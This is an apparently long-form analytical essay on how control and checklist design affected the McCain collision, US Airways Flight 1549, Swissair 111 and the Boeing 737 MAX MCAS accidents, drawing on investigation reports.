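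The helmsman did not press the button because he believed that it sent control to the stern. The button was labelled as an override to manual, and the officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch, believed that the ship was already in backup manual mode. She therefore skipped the one step that would have worked and ordered the helmsman to go on to the next. The ship had been in backup manual mode until 05:20:39, when steering moved to the lee helm and changed to computer-assisted mode.

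This was a mode error of omission, and the mode had changed as part of the same accidental transfer that caused the emergency.

Sailors then ran to aft steering, the backup steering compartment near the stern, and took control. Control later returned to the bridge, for reasons GlobalSpec does not explain, and the sailors in aft steering had to take it again. Steering had now moved at least four times in just over three minutes, although the captain had wanted it to stay where it was.

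The stern console was also still set to 33 degrees of left rudder, and the sailor there did not check this before he took control. As a result, the emergency procedure briefly steered the ship harder toward the tanker. By the time the rudders were 15 degrees to the right, less than a minute remained before the collision.

The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports that the crew could still have avoided the collision 30 seconds before impact. That is hard to reconcile with the timeline, since by about then they had control and had turned the rudders right, and they still collided. A harder turn or a change in engine power might have done more. But the NTSB's finding about the red button concerns a much earlier moment and is better evidence of how much time the crew lost to the mistaken diagnosis.

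Warning the other ships would also have taken only a short radio call, which the captain's standing orders required. Without that call, the master of the Alnic MC at first assumed that the destroyer would pass ahead of him, and he did not slow down until 05:23.

### Why the NTSB did not blame the screen alone

In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB concluded that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely, but it named the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship as the probable cause. That lack of oversight resulted in insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The contributing factors were the crew's loss of situational awareness, their failure to follow the emergency procedure, and the use of backup manual mode.

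Even with time to read, the sailors could not have learned the whole task from the written procedures and technical manual. The procedures left out most of what they were trying to do, including how to move the throttles between bridge stations and how to link them, and did not warn that some actions would unlink the throttles automatically. The manual did not explain the "ganged" indicator on the screen.

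The US Navy later said that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to use the console if steering failed. The helmsman had qualified seven weeks earlier and had steered the ship alone only six times. The lee helmsman and the supervisor who was helping him were on loan from USS Antietam, a cruiser with different controls. The captain had signed the supervisor's qualification card on the day the supervisor arrived. Sailors could qualify without showing that they could transfer control between stations, and the chief petty officer responsible for teaching them had himself received less than an hour of instruction.

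The 14 people on the bridge were also tired. They had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept at all that night. Fatigue makes a small green label easier to miss, though nobody can say whether a rested crew would have seen it.

To give his sailors an extra hour of sleep, the captain waited until 06:00 to call the sea and anchor detail, the larger and more specialized team that a ship uses to enter port. His navigator and second-in-command had advised against the delay. With that team in place, the bridge would already have been set up with specialists steering and handling the engines separately, and he would have had no reason to split those duties while the ship was in traffic. The Navy judged that a collision would then have been unlikely.

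A Navy spokesman told Miller and colleagues that the navigation system had not played a major role and that the accident had no single cause. The second claim is much easier to defend than the first. Better training might well have led someone to press the red button, but the crew would not have needed the button if control of the steering could not have moved between stations unnoticed.

### The return to mechanical throttles

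After the accident, the Navy surveyed its crews about the controls. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's ship programs, said crews most often asked for throttles they could use, and that the Navy had made the destroyers' helm controls "overly complex". He gave no figures, and the crews answered after a fatal collision had made the touchscreens notorious. The survey is good evidence of what sailors wanted, but it does not show how many errors they made with either kind of control.

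They have good reason for their preference. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the NTSB on the value of feeling a control move and seeing its position. A sailor can push two side-by-side levers with one hand, and if only one comes back, he and his supervisor can see it. Levers would therefore have made the mismatched propeller settings on the McCain much easier to notice.

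They would have helped less with the steering. The helmsman already had a physical wheel, and it did not show him that another station was in control. The software and the choice of mode caused that problem. The NTSB addressed it more directly by recommending that destroyers with this system use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, so that a transfer would again require action at both stations. It also asked the Navy to write the missing procedures and to make sailors demonstrate that they could transfer control.

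The refit has been slow. In 2019 the Navy planned to install the first throttles in the summer of 2020 and refit 32 existing destroyers over about seven years. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) describes sailors from USS Fitzgerald practising on the new equipment in a Philadelphia laboratory because their ship did not have it yet. USS Ted Stevens, which was to be the first destroyer built with the throttles, finished its builder's sea trials only in September 2025, according to SlashGear's *The US Navy Is Modernizing Its Arleigh Burke Destroyers*.

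By then the Navy was also replacing the software. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) reports that USS Delbert D. Black would be the first destroyer with a new steering and propulsion system developed for aircraft carriers. Neither Ell nor Sullivan says how many ships the Navy has refitted, so it is unclear whether the seven-year plan is on schedule.

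None of these accounts includes before-and-after measurements, such as how long crews take to transfer control or how often they leave the throttles mismatched. Collision statistics would not show whether the new controls help either, because such accidents are rare and after 2017 the Navy also changed its training and introduced watch schedules that protect sailors' sleep. A test at the Philadelphia laboratory would give better evidence. Its staff can simulate faults on a copy of a destroyer's bridge and could give the same emergency to crews using the old and new controls.

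Until the Navy finishes its gradual refit, a sailor on loan to another destroyer may still have to learn unfamiliar controls. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* compares the differences between control systems to those between versions of Windows, and warns that a sailor qualified on one system may not be able to operate another safely. The lee helmsman on the McCain had come from a ship with a very different console.

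## Emergency checklists in airliners

Airline pilots handle most emergencies by working through a written checklist. The people who write it choose the steps and their order years in advance, and they have to assume how much time the crew will have. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of Canada geese just after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 2,800 feet. The pilots needed a checklist that Airbus had written for a much higher altitude. The captain landed the airplane on the Hudson River three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and all 155 people on board survived.

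### Flight 1549

The cockpit recording and flight data show unusually precisely how the pilots spent that time. The times below come from the transcript in the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

| Time after the bird strike | What the pilots did |
|---|---|
| 7 s | The captain turned on the engine ignition |
| 10 s | The captain started the auxiliary power unit |
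| 12 s | The captain took over the controls from the first officer |
| 17 s | The captain asked for the checklist |
| 39 s | The first officer read out the first step |
| 1 min 49 s | The first officer reached the steps for switching the engines off and on again |
| 2 min 33 s | The first officer reported that the engines had not restarted, and the captain called for the flaps |
| 3 min 32 s | The airplane touched the water |

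The three-page checklist had three parts. Part 1 covered restarting the engines, Part 2 what to do once a restart had worked or failed, and Part 3 a forced landing or a ditching. Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet. The company expected a double engine failure to happen at high altitude, where airliners spend most of their time, and had not considered a version for low altitude.

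That assumption affected the pace of the steps. Part 1 contained three waits of 30 seconds, one to see whether the engines would restart and two to clear the combustion chambers before another attempt. A crew gliding down from 20,000 feet at the checklist's average rate of 1,600 feet per minute has more than 12 minutes, which is enough time for 90 seconds of waiting. The first officer had 173 seconds left when he began to read. He read out the instruction to wait 30 seconds, and six seconds later he called out that the right engine's switch was back on. He later told investigators he was not sure that he had waited the full time.

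The pilots completed nine of the 15 steps that the NTSB lists for Part 1, or about a third of the whole checklist. They never started Parts 2 and 3.

The attempts to restart the engines could not have worked. Both engines were still burning fuel, but the geese had wrecked the parts that compress the air. No instrument showed the pilots this damage, and the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds on the attempts. The NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose such damage in the time they had. It recommended sensors that could show a crew whether an engine was beyond recovery. The U.S. Navy had already demonstrated the idea on a fighter engine, but that project and two similar ones had ended for lack of money.

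#### The step the captain took early

The auxiliary power unit is a small turbine that supplies electricity when the engines cannot. Starting it was the eleventh step of Part 1, after the first attempts to restart the engines. The captain started it ten seconds after the bird strike, before he asked for the checklist. If the pilots had followed the printed order, they would have run out of time before reaching that step.

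According to the NTSB, the power unit guaranteed the electricity supply and kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which prevents the pilot from stalling the airplane. In the last 50 feet, the captain could therefore pull his control stick all the way back to soften the landing without risking a stall, and he did. The protection also weakened his final commands to raise the nose, but the NTSB still judged that starting the unit early had improved the outcome.

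#### The steps nobody reached

Part 3 required the crew to set the flaps for ditching before the airplane descended through 3,000 feet. Flight 1549 never climbed above about 3,060 feet, so the crew would have had to finish the checklist almost as soon as the engines failed.

The pilots also never pressed the ditching pushbutton, which closes the valves below the waterline so that the airplane floats longer. Pressing it probably would not have helped much, because the impact broke open the underside of the rear fuselage and let water in. The airplane was descending at 12.5 feet per second when it hit the water, more than three times the rate that Airbus had assumed for a ditching.

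Pressing the ditching pushbutton in advance would be unsafe. The AAIB (2026), which investigates air accidents in the UK, describes an A320 crew who had to make an emergency descent because cabin pressure was falling. The commander noticed that the ditching pushbutton was on, and the pressure returned to normal once the crew switched it off. The operator and Airbus responded by amending the de-icing checklist, which suggests that someone had pressed the button for de-icing and left it on.

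Part 2 contained airspeed advice that was more relevant to the Hudson landing. The captain flew slower than the recommended gliding speed for most of the descent, which made it harder to level off above the water and contributed to the hard impact. But he already knew the recommended speed and believed he was flying it. The NTSB attributed his difficulty partly to stress and workload, which reading the number in a checklist would not have removed. A colleague watching the airspeed might have helped more, but the first officer began calling out height and speed only after reporting that the engines would not restart.

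Even the complete checklist lacked a useful step, which was to silence the terrain alarms. Airbus had included this step in a separate ditching checklist but left it out in 2005, when it merged the ditching procedure into the engine-failure checklist because crews had found it hard to jump between procedures. On Flight 1549, terrain alarms sounded repeatedly during the final descent and probably suppressed the automatic warning that the airplane was too slow. Merging the checklists was a form of batching that spared crews from turning pages but made the engine-failure checklist longer.

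#### Did the checklist cost them a runway?

After the accident, pilots in a simulator tried to reach an airport. They landed successfully in eight of 15 attempts when they turned back immediately. Investigators considered an immediate turn unrealistic, since a real crew needs time to understand what has happened. In the only attempt with a 35-second delay, the pilot did not reach the runway.

On US Airways Flight 1549, the first officer read out the first step of the checklist 39 seconds after the bird strike. By then it was probably too late to return to LaGuardia, although the evidence for this is a single simulator attempt. While he read, the captain was flying and choosing a place to land. The long checklist occupied the first officer, but it probably did not determine where the airplane came down.

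The survival of everyone on board is weak evidence that unfinished checklists do little harm. The NTSB attributed this outcome to the pilots' teamwork, but also to daylight, calm water, nearby ferries and an airplane that happened to carry equipment for long flights over water.

### Swissair Flight 111

On Flight 1549, an urgent step came too late in the checklist. With the smoke checklists of the 1990s, a crew could spend a long time looking for the source of the smoke when it might have been better to land.

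On 2 September 1998, a Swissair MD-11 was flying from New York to Geneva with 229 people on board. About 53 minutes after departure, at 33,000 feet, the pilots noticed an odd smell and then a little smoke, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report*. They turned toward Halifax. Their emergency checklists included three for smoke or fumes, and the one for smoke of unknown origin had them switch off electrical systems in stages to find the fault.

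That checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes. The airplane crashed into the sea about 20 minutes after the crew first detected the problem, killing everyone on board. According to the Canadian findings reprinted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, no regulation limited how long such a checklist could take.

BTW Media gives a timeline of the last minutes of the recording. The airplane was well above its normal landing weight, and at 01:20:48 the pilots were discussing whether to dump fuel. At 01:23:45 the captain cut power to the cabin, the first item on the smoke checklist. The autopilot disconnected 24 seconds later, other systems failed in quick succession, and within another 45 seconds the crew told controllers they had to land immediately.

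Even the checklist's first item, cutting power to the cabin, came too early. It should have followed a step to turn on the cabin's emergency lights. Without that step, the cabin crew had to prepare for the landing by flashlight for a time.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded in *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* that the fire spread too quickly for the crew to have landed at Halifax, even if they had started descending at the first smell. A shorter checklist therefore may not have saved the airplane. The accident is better evidence about slower fires, where 20 minutes of fault-finding could use up the time a crew needs to land.

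An international group of manufacturers, airlines, pilots and officials began revising smoke checklists in late 2004. It produced a shorter template that prompts crews to consider landing immediately.

A checklist can also delay a crew on the ground if its steps are better suited to flight. In October 2016, an engine on an American Airlines Boeing 767 broke apart and caught fire during takeoff in Chicago, and the crew stopped on the runway. American used the same engine-fire checklist, based on Boeing's, in flight and on the ground. According to Runway Girl Network, the NTSB found that this checklist delayed the crew in shutting down the engine and ordering an evacuation. Dealing with the fire first makes sense in flight, where nobody can evacuate, but on the ground every step before the evacuation order keeps passengers beside the fire. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Revised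 Checklist for Engine Fire Emergencies* (2018) reports that the NTSB asked for ground procedures that get people out quickly.

### What changed after the Hudson landing

The NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the U.S. regulator, and its European counterpart to require manufacturers to write a checklist for a double engine failure at low altitude. It also wanted U.S. airlines to train pilots for such a failure in simulators. The US Airways simulator exercise had started at 25,000 feet and ended when the crew restarted an engine. Crews always managed this, so they never had to decide when to stop trying.

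The NTSB also asked the FAA for guidelines on designing all emergency checklists, covering their length, the time and mental effort they take, and the order of critical items, such as starting the auxiliary power unit. It suggested including "gates", which send a crew straight to the relevant part. For example, "if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet, go to step 27" would have taken the Flight 1549 crew past most of the restart attempts. A gate adds a decision, but this one only requires a glance at the altimeter.

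The FAA published a reading list on checklist design in March 2010, two months before the NTSB adopted its report. The NTSB found the list inadequate.

Airbus crews now have a short procedure for an emergency landing with all engines failed. A pilot in the forum discussion *All Eng Fail and Eng Dual Failure with or wo Fuel* calls it "the Hudson checklist" and recalls that Airbus wrote it in response to the Flight 1549 accident. He describes it as a procedure for a crew who will soon hit the ground or water and have no time to troubleshoot. Unlike the longer procedures, it does not distinguish between having fuel and having none. The American VA's *AIRBUS A319/A320/A321 QRH* (2023), a handbook for flight-simulator users, places an "Emergency Landing - All Engine Failure" page on the back cover, where a crew can find it without an index. Neither source is official, and the link to Flight 1549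 is plausible but rests on one pilot's memory.

The longer procedure is still necessary at high altitude, where a crew who went straight to the landing checklist might give up an engine that they could have restarted. Airbus describes a crew who lost all engine power at 24,000 feet and took 8 minutes and 26 seconds to restart one engine. By then they had descended 14,900 feet. Flight 1549 had less than half that time and about a fifth of that height. According to Airbus' *Flight Ops*, the company has since improved its restart procedure across its fleet.

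Writing a separate checklist for each situation has limits. In a NASA review of voluntary reports, cited by the NTSB, crews handled over 86% of "textbook" emergencies (those with a good checklist) well, but only about 7% of the others. The difference almost certainly overstates how much a checklist helps, because an emergency without a good checklist is often one that nobody foresaw, and would be harder even with one.

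Burian, a NASA researcher, observes that the people who write emergency checklists expect crews to use them in certain ways, at certain times and under certain conditions. The approval process does not always test those expectations. An FAA test pilot explained at the hearing on Flight 1549 that evaluators check whether the airplane's systems respond properly to each step. They had not checked whether pilots could achieve the gentle touchdown that the ditching procedure called for. In 12 usable simulator runs, only one pilot, an Airbus test pilot using a special technique, made a sufficiently shallow approach.

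### What to memorize and what to do first

Crews perform some steps, which airlines call *memory items*, before they open a checklist. This saves the time it takes to find the right page. On Flight 1549, that took 22 seconds, counting from the captain's request to the first step. This was quick because the first officer had just finished his A320 training and knew that the procedure was listed on the back cover of the handbook.

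PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundamentals* (2023) reports that airlines have been cutting memory items, typically to between one and three for each emergency. Engine fires and rapid loss of cabin pressure still have them, as does a runaway stabilizer on the Boeing 737. Memory is unreliable under stress. In one emergency descent, for example, the pilots forgot the speedbrake. Au adds that people learn to keep fear from affecting their performance only through repeated exposure to danger, which pilots of modern airliners rarely get.

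The advice is different for pilots of smaller airplanes with more than one engine. After five accidents in which one engine lost power, the NTSB told these pilots to know their memory items for an engine failure at low altitude. AeroSafety World's *NTSB Urges Improved Preparedness for Engine Failure* (2020) quotes the agency's warning that experience alone does not prevent a loss of control. The two positions are compatible, because a step is worth memorizing if the crew has no time to look it up and the list is short enough to remember.

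The best order of steps depends on how long each one takes as well as how urgent it is. Suppose that a crew has to perform two steps, A and B, which take t<sub>A</sub> and t<sub>B</sub> seconds. Each second of delay costs c<sub>A</sub> for the first and c<sub>B</sub> for the second, in whatever unit measures the harm. Doing A first delays B by t<sub>A</sub> seconds, and doing B first delays A by t<sub>B</sub>. A should come first when

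c<sub>A</sub> ÷ t<sub>A</sub> > c<sub>B</sub> ÷ t<sub>B</sub>

On Flight 1549, the captain needed about two seconds to start the auxiliary power unit, but the printed checklist placed this step after at least 60 seconds of waiting for the engines. Restarting the engines first made sense only if a second's delay to the restart was about 30 times as harmful as a second's delay to the power unit. That is conceivable at 30,000 feet with two healthy engines, but it was clearly false at 3,000 feet with wrecked ones, though the crew could not see the damage.

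The rule is to do quick, useful steps first, but it is reliable only if the order does not change what each step does and people do one step at a time. The order mattered for the Swissair crew, who needed to turn on the lights before they cut the power. Two pilots can also divide the work, so one can turn toward an airport while the other looks for the source of the smoke.

### Electronic checklists

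A paper checklist demands work of its own. The pilot has to find it, hold it and keep his place, and an article hosted by the FAA (2023) cites this as a reason why paper creates more workload than an electronic version. On a screen, the system can also sense the state of the airplane and take over part of the bookkeeping. Boorman (2001) matched common errors in emergency checklists to features meant to prevent them:

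| Error with an emergency checklist | Electronic feature |
|---|---|
| The crew opens the wrong checklist | The system queues the right one when it detects the fault |
| The crew skips a checklist or leaves it incomplete | The queue keeps unfinished checklists in view |
| The crew follows the wrong branch | A box moves to the next step in the correct branch |
| The crew forgets a step meant for later in the flight | The system adds it to the approach or landing checklist |
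| The crew forgets a new limitation caused by the fault | The system collects such notes, and the crew must review them before landing |

These features address real weaknesses, including the wrong checklist choices that Au counted, but the designers' intentions don't show how many errors crews avoided. The queue helps only with faults that the airplane's sensors can detect.

The A320 had a system that detected many faults and displayed the steps for handling them. For six emergencies, including a double engine failure, US Airways told its crews to use the paper handbook instead. The newer A350 and A380 display the procedure for a failure of all engines on the screen, but A320 crews still use the handbook.

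Automatic sensing could have saved the Flight 1549 crew some time. The first officer read out the ignition step and waited for the captain's reply, although the captain had turned the ignition on half a minute earlier. They also spent about five seconds establishing that electrical power was available. A system that marked both items as complete would have saved around nine seconds, and one that used the airplane's altitude to apply the NTSB's gate would have saved far more. A screen showing the same high-altitude procedure with the same waits would have saved little time.

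Crews may stop checking for themselves, which is dangerous because a sensor can confirm that a pilot has moved the switch for the left engine, but not that the left engine is the one on fire. As with the firing sequence on the Vincennes, a crew could complete every step correctly and still act on a mistaken identification.

In the NASA study *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave airline crews a simulated engine emergency in which they could mistakenly shut down the wrong engine. They compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones, and crews who performed the steps from memory with crews who read them. They concluded that memorized steps and reliance on the checklist's own display of the airplane's state both discourage crews from gathering information and can lead to dangerous errors.

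Memory items and automatic sensing both shorten the configuration steps, but they can do so by removing a moment when a pilot would have looked at the engine instruments. This matters little when the correct action is obvious or easy to undo. The captain of Flight 1549, for example, risked almost nothing by starting the auxiliary power unit without discussion. Shutting down an engine is riskier because a crew that chooses the wrong one may lose the only thrust it has. A designer could let the system tick off steps that are obvious or easy to undo, but still require both pilots to compare the engine instruments before shutting down an engine. The comparison would take a few seconds and could reveal a wrong diagnosis, which a sensor on the switch could not.

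The study involved a single type of emergency and early electronic checklists, so it cannot establish how often crews make this mistake with current ones. The review *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, which was not peer-reviewed, found that electronic checklists had reduced some errors and introduced new kinds. Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) took automation further in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, arguing that time pressure, stress and competing tasks already burden a crew's decisions. A good trial of such a system would include some emergencies in which the sensors indicate the wrong fault. Otherwise, the fastest crews will appear to perform best, even if they have stopped checking for such errors.

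## Stopping an automatic system in flight: the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both airplanes were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each flight, a single faulty sensor caused an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down. When the pilots corrected this, MCAS paused for five seconds and started again.

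The night before the Lion Air accident, a different crew had the same fault in the same airplane and landed safely.

### How MCAS acted on one sensor

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small movable wing at the tail. The airplane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

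KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on Flight 610, describes the original logic:

1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up and the sensor's reading passed a threshold.
2. It tilted the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about ten seconds.
3. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel.
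4. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again.

In a real approach to a stall, the angle of attack would fall and MCAS would return the stabilizer to where it had been, but a false reading stayed high. On the Lion Air airplane, an engineer had just fitted a repaired left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high.

The designers had assumed that pilots would trim the airplane all the way back to neutral. The limit of 2.5 degrees therefore applied to each input, and nothing limited the total. If MCAS moves the stabilizer by m degrees each time and the pilot restores only c, then after n rounds the airplane is out of trim by

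n × (m − c)

A quick touch on the trim switch restored only a fraction of a degree but reset MCAS, which could then move the stabilizer another 2.5 degrees nose-down. If each touch restored 0.5 degrees, the stabilizer would be 4 degrees further nose-down after two rounds. Flight 610 had about 6 degrees of nose-down travel available when MCAS first acted.

MCAS also moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots could. With the flaps up, the pilots' switches ran the trim motor at low speed, while MCAS ran it at high speed. At one point on Flight 610, MCAS moved the stabilizer 1.5 degrees in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds on the switch to undo it.

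Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupted any trim movement in the opposite direction. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active, because a pilot approaching a stall would often be pulling back when MCAS had to push the nose down.

### The steps needed to stop it

The faulty sensor also triggered other warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages reported that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. None of these warnings indicated a problem with the stabilizer. The best clue was the trim wheel beside each pilot's knee, which turned whenever the stabilizer moved. But the wheel also turned during normal flight, because another automatic function adjusted the trim after takeoff.

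To stop MCAS and recover, the pilots had to:

1. recognize that the stabilizer was moving when it should not;
2. hold the nose up with the column and use the trim switches to bring the stabilizer back;
3. move a cutout switch behind the thrust levers, which removed power from the trim motor;
4. turn the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight.

The cutout was a *stop control* that disabled the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS. After using it, the pilots had to correct any remaining out-of-trim condition by hand. The best time to use it was therefore just after fully trimming the airplane with the electric trim, in the five seconds before MCAS could start again.

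Under Boeing's existing checklist for a "runaway stabilizer", pilots had to hold the column, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, use the cutout switches and trim by hand. As summarized in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the checklist had no separate step for restoring the trim electrically before using the cutout switches.

### Three crews with the same kind of fault

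| | Lion Air 43 (landed) | Lion Air 610 (crashed) | Ethiopian 302 (crashed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | 59° |
| First use of the trim switches | After a 10-second MCAS input | 11 seconds after MCAS began | 12 seconds after MCAS began |
| MCAS inputs before the cutout | At least three | More than 20, with no cutout | Two |
| Airplane's trim after the cutout | Manageable by hand | – | Still well nose-down |

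#### Lion Air 43

The captain of Flight 43 knew that an engineer had replaced the left sensor that day. When his column began to shake after takeoff, he gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and found that his own were wrong. As he looked down for the handbook, an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat noticed that the airplane was descending.

After three automatic inputs, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided the stabilizer was running away and cut its power with the cutout switches. This was more than two minutes after he had told controllers about an instrument failure, so even the successful crew did not respond within seconds. He later restored the power, saw the nose-down trimming return almost at once, and switched the power off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

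The crew of this flight stopped MCAS without knowing it existed. They also had a third pilot to watch the flight path, which the crew of Flight 610 did not have.

After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the control-column feel system. He did not mention the shaking column or the cutout switches in the maintenance log, and someone returned the switches to normal. The engineer in Jakarta flushed part of the airspeed system, cleaned an electrical connector and released the airplane. The next crew therefore started without knowing that the cutout switches had helped the previous crew control the airplane.

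A missing alert made the diagnosis harder. Boeing had intended every MAX to warn the crew when its angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software gave the warning only if the airline had bought an optional display, which Lion Air had not. KNKT concluded that the crew of Flight 43 would most likely have reported such an alert, and that the related maintenance task would have revealed the bad sensor.

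#### Lion Air 610

The captain of Flight 610 was flying the airplane and corrected MCAS quite well. MCAS made its first input when the flaps were fully retracted. He had the first officer extend them again, which prevented further inputs for about two minutes. The flaps then went back up, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS restarted as soon as they were fully retracted. Over the next five minutes the captain countered 21 inputs, about one every 15 seconds.

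Meanwhile, the first officer was trying to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. He began reading it three minutes and 40 seconds after the captain first asked for its memory items. The checklist could not have solved the problem quickly, because one step required the pilots to compare their airspeed readings with the airplane stable and in trim, which MCAS prevented. Under that step, a difference of more than 20 knots indicated a faulty instrument, and their readings differed by about 15.

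The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The stabilizer was at 5.4 units on the cockpit scale, where each unit is one degree and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. According to KNKT, the captain had been able to hold his altitude when he kept the stabilizer above 5 units.

| Time (UTC) | MCAS trims nose-down | First officer trims nose-up | Setting reached | Pull on the column |
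|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | Not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |

MCAS started again at 23:31:53, and the flight recorder stopped a second later. In the last minute, the first officer had trimmed the nose up for ten seconds, while MCAS had trimmed it down for more than 23. His pull on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the 75-pound limit for a short two-handed pull in certification tests.

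The first officer had spent most of the previous five minutes reading and talking to controllers, so he may not have realized how much trimming the captain had been doing. The captain had used the available time on repeated corrections, which kept the airplane flying but also kept the fault going. Using the cutout switches once, after a full correction, would have ended the need for these repeated corrections.

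#### Ethiopian 302

The crew of Flight 302 used the cutout much sooner, after the second MCAS input. The captain had only partly corrected the first input. He fully countered the second, but some nose-down trim remained from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and moved them.

That stopped MCAS, but the pilots still had to pull on the column to stay level. According to the initial findings that KNKT summarizes, they tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. The most likely reason is the force of the air on the tail. When a pilot pulls back against a nose-down stabilizer, air pushing on the elevators, the hinged panels at the stabilizer's rear edge, makes the manual trim wheel harder to turn. This force grows with speed, and the airplane was flying fast with its engines still near takeoff power.

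About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs by the pilots. The NTSB inferred from these that the cutout switches were no longer in the cutout position. Restoring power made sense if the pilots could not turn the trim wheel, but it also let MCAS control the motor again. Five seconds after these inputs, MCAS trimmed nose-down again and the airplane dived.

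The pilots were correct to use the cutout, but they used it after MCAS had moved the stabilizer and before they had moved it back. If they had first held the trim switch for longer, the airplane would probably have taken much less force to control.

Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) blamed only Boeing, and American and French investigators harshly criticized the report. The NTSB (2023) said the report had paid too little attention to human performance. That need not mean blaming the pilots, since how people perform under several alarms at once also depends on the design.

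### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In 2012, Boeing used a flight simulator to assess the danger of an unwanted MCAS input. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would easily recognize the input, could counter it with the normal controls and would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the column. Boeing rated the hazard as "major", meaning a significant loss of safety margin or a heavier workload. This rating is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

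An "immediate" pilot response usually meant one within about four seconds. In 2020, a U.S. House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS input in the simulator and found the result catastrophic.

The captains of Flights 610 and 302 first used their trim switches 11 and 12 seconds after MCAS began. They may have pulled on the column earlier, so these figures don't show when they noticed a problem. Both planes kept flying for several minutes after the first MCAS input, so the test pilot's result cannot have applied to every speed and altitude. It was still a warning that the outcome depended on a quick response.

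In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS input from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at low speed. It tested the larger input in the simulator and rated it "minor". At high speed the limit had barely changed, so Boeing kept the earlier results and the "major" rating. But Boeing had defined the hazards as single movements of the stabilizer and had not included a function that would act again after each correction.

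The NTSB mainly criticized how Boeing created the fault in these tests. Engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a bad sensor. The test pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn, but they did not also have a shaking column or conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The test therefore removed most of the difficulty of detecting and diagnosing the fault, which took up much of the real crews' time.

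In December 2018, investigators recreated the Lion Air flights in a Boeing simulator. Repeated MCAS inputs added to the simulator pilots' workload and made the airspeed checklist hard to finish. When the pilots trimmed only briefly, the nose-down trim accumulated until they could no longer hold altitude with the column. After two full MCAS inputs without correction, one participant called the column "too heavy". The simulator pilots knew what was coming, so the fault was probably harder to diagnose in flight.

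### Did the existing procedure cover the failure?

Boeing had reasoned that pilots would treat continuous unwanted trimming as a runaway stabilizer and follow the existing checklist. The FAA relied on that checklist in an emergency directive nine days after the Lion Air accident. The directive described the effects of a bad sensor and told pilots to set the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

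The crew of Flight 43 used the procedure successfully, and so did the pilots in the 2018 simulator exercise. If the crew of Flight 610 had used it while the captain still had the airplane in trim, they would very likely have survived.

MCAS stopped when a pilot pressed the trim switch, paused for five seconds and then resumed, so it did not look much like a continuous trim runaway. A pilot could reasonably conclude that the correction had worked. The airspeed warnings also led to a different checklist, and the Lion Air crews had not been trained on MCAS.

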